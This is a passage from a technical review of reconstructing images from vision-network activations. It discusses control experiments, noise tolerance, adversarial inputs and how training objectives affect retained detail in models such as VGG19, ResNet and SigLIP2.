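where $d$ is an error such as MSE or LPIPS. If $\Delta$ is zero, the activations of the right photograph help no more than those of the wrong one, and any resemblance comes from the prior. If $\tilde{x}$ is another photograph of the same class, such as a second parrot, $\Delta$ measures what the activations reveal beyond the class.

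The overall result for RepVGG-A0's layer 21 is hardly in doubt, since DCI's error is far below that of a plain grey rectangle. The control would be more useful for checking particular details, such as the background or the texture of the feathers, and for layer 22, where a "recognisable" reconstruction could show little more than a typical member of the class.

To measure how much of the recovery depends on what the target network has learned, one can train the same kind of decoder for a copy of the network with random weights and compare the recovered images at each depth. If the untrained network gives equally good images at layer 16, the architecture is enough to explain the recovery there. If it gives better images at layer 22, training has probably made that layer discard detail or made the detail harder to extract. Both decoders should use the same proxies, because the untrained network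 has no statistics from real photographs to use in making its own.

Dong and colleagues report neither control. When Gilbert and colleagues ran tests on VGG16, their decoder produced images almost as accurate from random activations as from reconstructed ones, which shows why controls matter.

One can also edit the activations and check whether the recovered image changes as expected. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, did this with SigLIP2, a vision transformer that learns partly from matching images with text. They swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs and compared the activations before and after. From these pairs they calculated a matrix $Q$ that turns the original activations $f$ at each position into those of the swapped image:

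$$f^* = Qf, \qquad Q^\top Q = I, \qquad QQ = I.$$

The conditions mean that $Q$ preserves lengths and that applying it twice restores the original, just as swapping two colours twice does. Applying $Q$ to the activations of new photographs made the decoder produce almost the same images as it did from photographs with swapped colours. The decoder was trained on images with ordinary colours, so its output reflected the activations even where they conflicted with its prior.

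### How much noise recovery tolerates

Information may also be present in a form that even the slightest disturbance destroys. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, tested this by adding Gaussian noise to a layer's activations and trying to recover the image. They searched for an image whose activations were as close as possible to the noisy ones, using deep image prior to favour natural images. They measured the noise by correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation coefficient between the original and noisy activations, so 0 means a perfect correlation and 1 means none.

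In the lower layers of VGG19, a 19-layer classifier, they still recovered images accurately at a distance of 0.7, with a correlation distance of less than 0.1 between the recovered and original pixels. Some of the lower and middle layers gave nearly perfect images even at 0.8. If the noise is independent of the activations and has $s$ times their standard deviation, the expected correlation is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2}}.$$

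A distance of 0.7 means $r = 0.3$, which gives $s \approx 3.2$, so the noise was more than three times as large as the variation it covered.

Recovery is still possible because the activations are highly redundant. One of the layers that Onoo and colleagues show has 802,816 activations, more than five for every number in the photograph, and neighbouring pixels also tend to be similar. If 100 activations depended on the same quantity and had independent noise, their average would have a tenth as much noise as a single activation. Searching for a matching image similarly reduces the effect of noise, since no natural image can reproduce most of the random noise.

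Onoo and colleagues define an image's representation size as the largest distance at which they can still recover it. Representation size tended to increase with the number of activations in a layer, though this relationship weakened in the higher layers. The early layers of two vision transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP, and of some language models also tolerated a lot of noise.

The choice of prior complicates some of these results. Images of random pixels had a representation size of zero in every layer, which Onoo and colleagues connect with how well the network has learned to handle an image. However, deep image prior is slow to fit noise, so the recovery method could fail on these images even if the activations described them fully. As a control for natural images, they removed the network and added the noise directly to the pixels. The tolerated distance was much smaller than in VGG19's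 middle layers, so the prior alone could not explain the recovery. They also report that their main findings hold without deep image prior.

Photographs that VGG19 classified correctly had larger representation sizes than those it misclassified, especially in later layers. The comparison used only eight photographs of each kind, so it is suggestive at best.

### Recovering adversarial images

Recovery tolerates random noise much better than adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Dong and colleagues made adversarial versions of photographs with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the classifier's error while keeping the total change small. For comparison, they added random noise of the same magnitude to the same photographs. DCI recovered the noisy versions well, but the images it recovered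 from the adversarial versions were chaotic.

The adversarial changes are small, so a perfect inverse would have returned something close to the original photograph in both cases. Dong and colleagues conclude that these changes disrupt the intermediate activations as well as the final prediction. That seems right, because small changes to the input can disrupt the recovered image only if the activations change a great deal or the inversion model is extremely sensitive to them.

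The activations may still hold the information needed to recover the photograph, even when DCI produces a chaotic image. DCI trains its modules on activations from synthetic images without adversarial changes, so the modules may fail on the unusual activations that these changes produce. An inversion model also trained on adversarial images might recover the photograph. Dong and colleagues suggest that the difference in recovered images could help detect attacks, but they show only a few examples, and an attacker who knew about the detector could look for changes that leave the recovered image intact.

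### Training objectives and retained detail

A network's training task affects how much of its input one can recover, even if its layers stay the same size. Dong and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs with one trained by MoCo v2, which uses no labels. MoCo v2 trains the network to match altered copies of the same photograph and distinguish them from other photographs. DCI's images from activations after 42 convolutions looked better for the MoCo v2 network.

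This makes sense because a network can classify two parrots correctly without telling them apart, but MoCo v2 training penalizes a network for confusing them. However, Dong and colleagues judged the difference from example pictures and gave no scores. DCI also makes its proxies from the target network's own statistics, so the two inversion models may have trained on proxies of different quality. Using the same proxies for both would give a fairer comparison.

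Teterwak and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-152 with a robust one, trained on adversarial images to resist them. People judged the image decoded from the robust network's class scores to be closer to the original in 76.5 per cent of pairs, and its LPIPS distance from the original was 0.314, against 0.376 for the ordinary network. Earlier work had recovered better images from robust networks by gradient descent on the pixels, but that might have been because robust networks have more useful gradients for the search. Teterwak and colleagues' decoder doesn't use the classifier's gradients, so their result suggests that robust class scores contain more detail about the image, though it could also mean that the same amount of detail is easier to decode.

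They also compared the ordinary ResNet-152 with Inception-V3, an older classifier with a different architecture. In example pictures, they found the ResNet images truer to the originals and the Inception images often more photorealistic, and concluded that ResNet appears to preserve more geometric detail. Their scores support this only weakly. People preferred the ResNet images in 52.7 per cent of 256 judgements, which is within the range expected by chance, and the LPIPS distances were close, at 0.376 for ResNet and 0.388 for Inception.

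Allakhverdov and colleagues made a similar comparison between SigLIP and its successor, SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP learns only to match images with their captions, while SigLIP2 also learns to write captions, fill in hidden parts of images and represent different views consistently. For a 224 by 224 photograph, each model outputs 14 by 14 vectors of 768 numbers, or 150,528 activations, which is as many numbers as the photograph contains. Neither model's activations allowed perfect recovery of the photograph, but images recovered from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals at all four resolutions they tested.

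Higher resolutions also gave better images, although the ratio of activations to pixel values stayed at one:

$$\frac{H}{16} \times \frac{W}{16} \times 768 = H \times W \times 3.$$

The number of activations per pixel therefore can't explain the improvement. In a larger version of the same photograph, each 16 by 16 patch covers a smaller part of the scene and usually contains less detail, so the same 768 numbers may describe it more fully.

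The decoders for these models were trained on 115,000 real photographs, so this is not zero-shot inversion. Allakhverdov and colleagues measured closeness by comparing CLIP and SigLIP2 embeddings, which summarise an image's content, instead of pixels. SigLIP2 might favour images recovered from its own activations, but CLIP gave the same ranking. The p-values were below 0.01 in every test, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but p-values do not measure its size. The two models were trained on different parts of the same web collection, one in English and the other multilingual, so the training objective may not be the only cause of the difference.

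The paper comparing SigLIP and SigLIP2 describes reconstruction quality as a direct measure of how much information the activations preserve. The data-processing argument supports only a lower bound, because a decoder can miss information that is present. The best possible reconstructions from SigLIP's activations could therefore match or surpass those from SigLIP2's, if SigLIP's information is harder to extract. Training decoders of several sizes for each model would help test this. If SigLIP2 kept the same lead as the decoders improved, a real difference in information would become more likely.

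### Information that a network doesn't use

A network can retain information about its input that has no effect on its prediction. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes an extreme case, using exactly invertible classifiers that have as many outputs as inputs and take their class scores from the first outputs, one per class. With photographs stored as 150,528 numbers and 1,000 classes, the other 149,528 outputs would play no part in the classification. One could still recover every pixel from the full set of outputs, including background details that do not influence the predicted class.

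This design also makes it possible to change the unused information on purpose. Let $z_s$ be the class scores of one photograph and $\tilde{z}_n$ the remaining outputs of another. Running the network backwards on the combination gives a new image,

$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n),$$

which has exactly the first photograph's class scores, however much it differs from that photograph. The paper reports that otherwise competitive classifiers are strikingly vulnerable to changes of this kind.

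The same distinction applies to ordinary classifiers, although they separate used and unused information less neatly. DCI recovers the position of an object after 21 layers of RepVGG-A0, which shows that the position is available there, but not that the last two layers use it to choose a class. To find out whether a network uses a property, one has to change the property and see whether the output changes. Dosovitskiy and Brox did this on a small scale by comparing AlexNet's predictions for recoloured versions of an apple, and concluded that colour can be very important for classification.

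Researchers could run the same test inside a network by editing its activations, as Allakhverdov and colleagues did to swap colours, and then passing the edited activations through the remaining layers. If the class scores stay the same, the network probably doesn't use colour to classify that photograph, although it may still need colour to tell a lemon from a lime.
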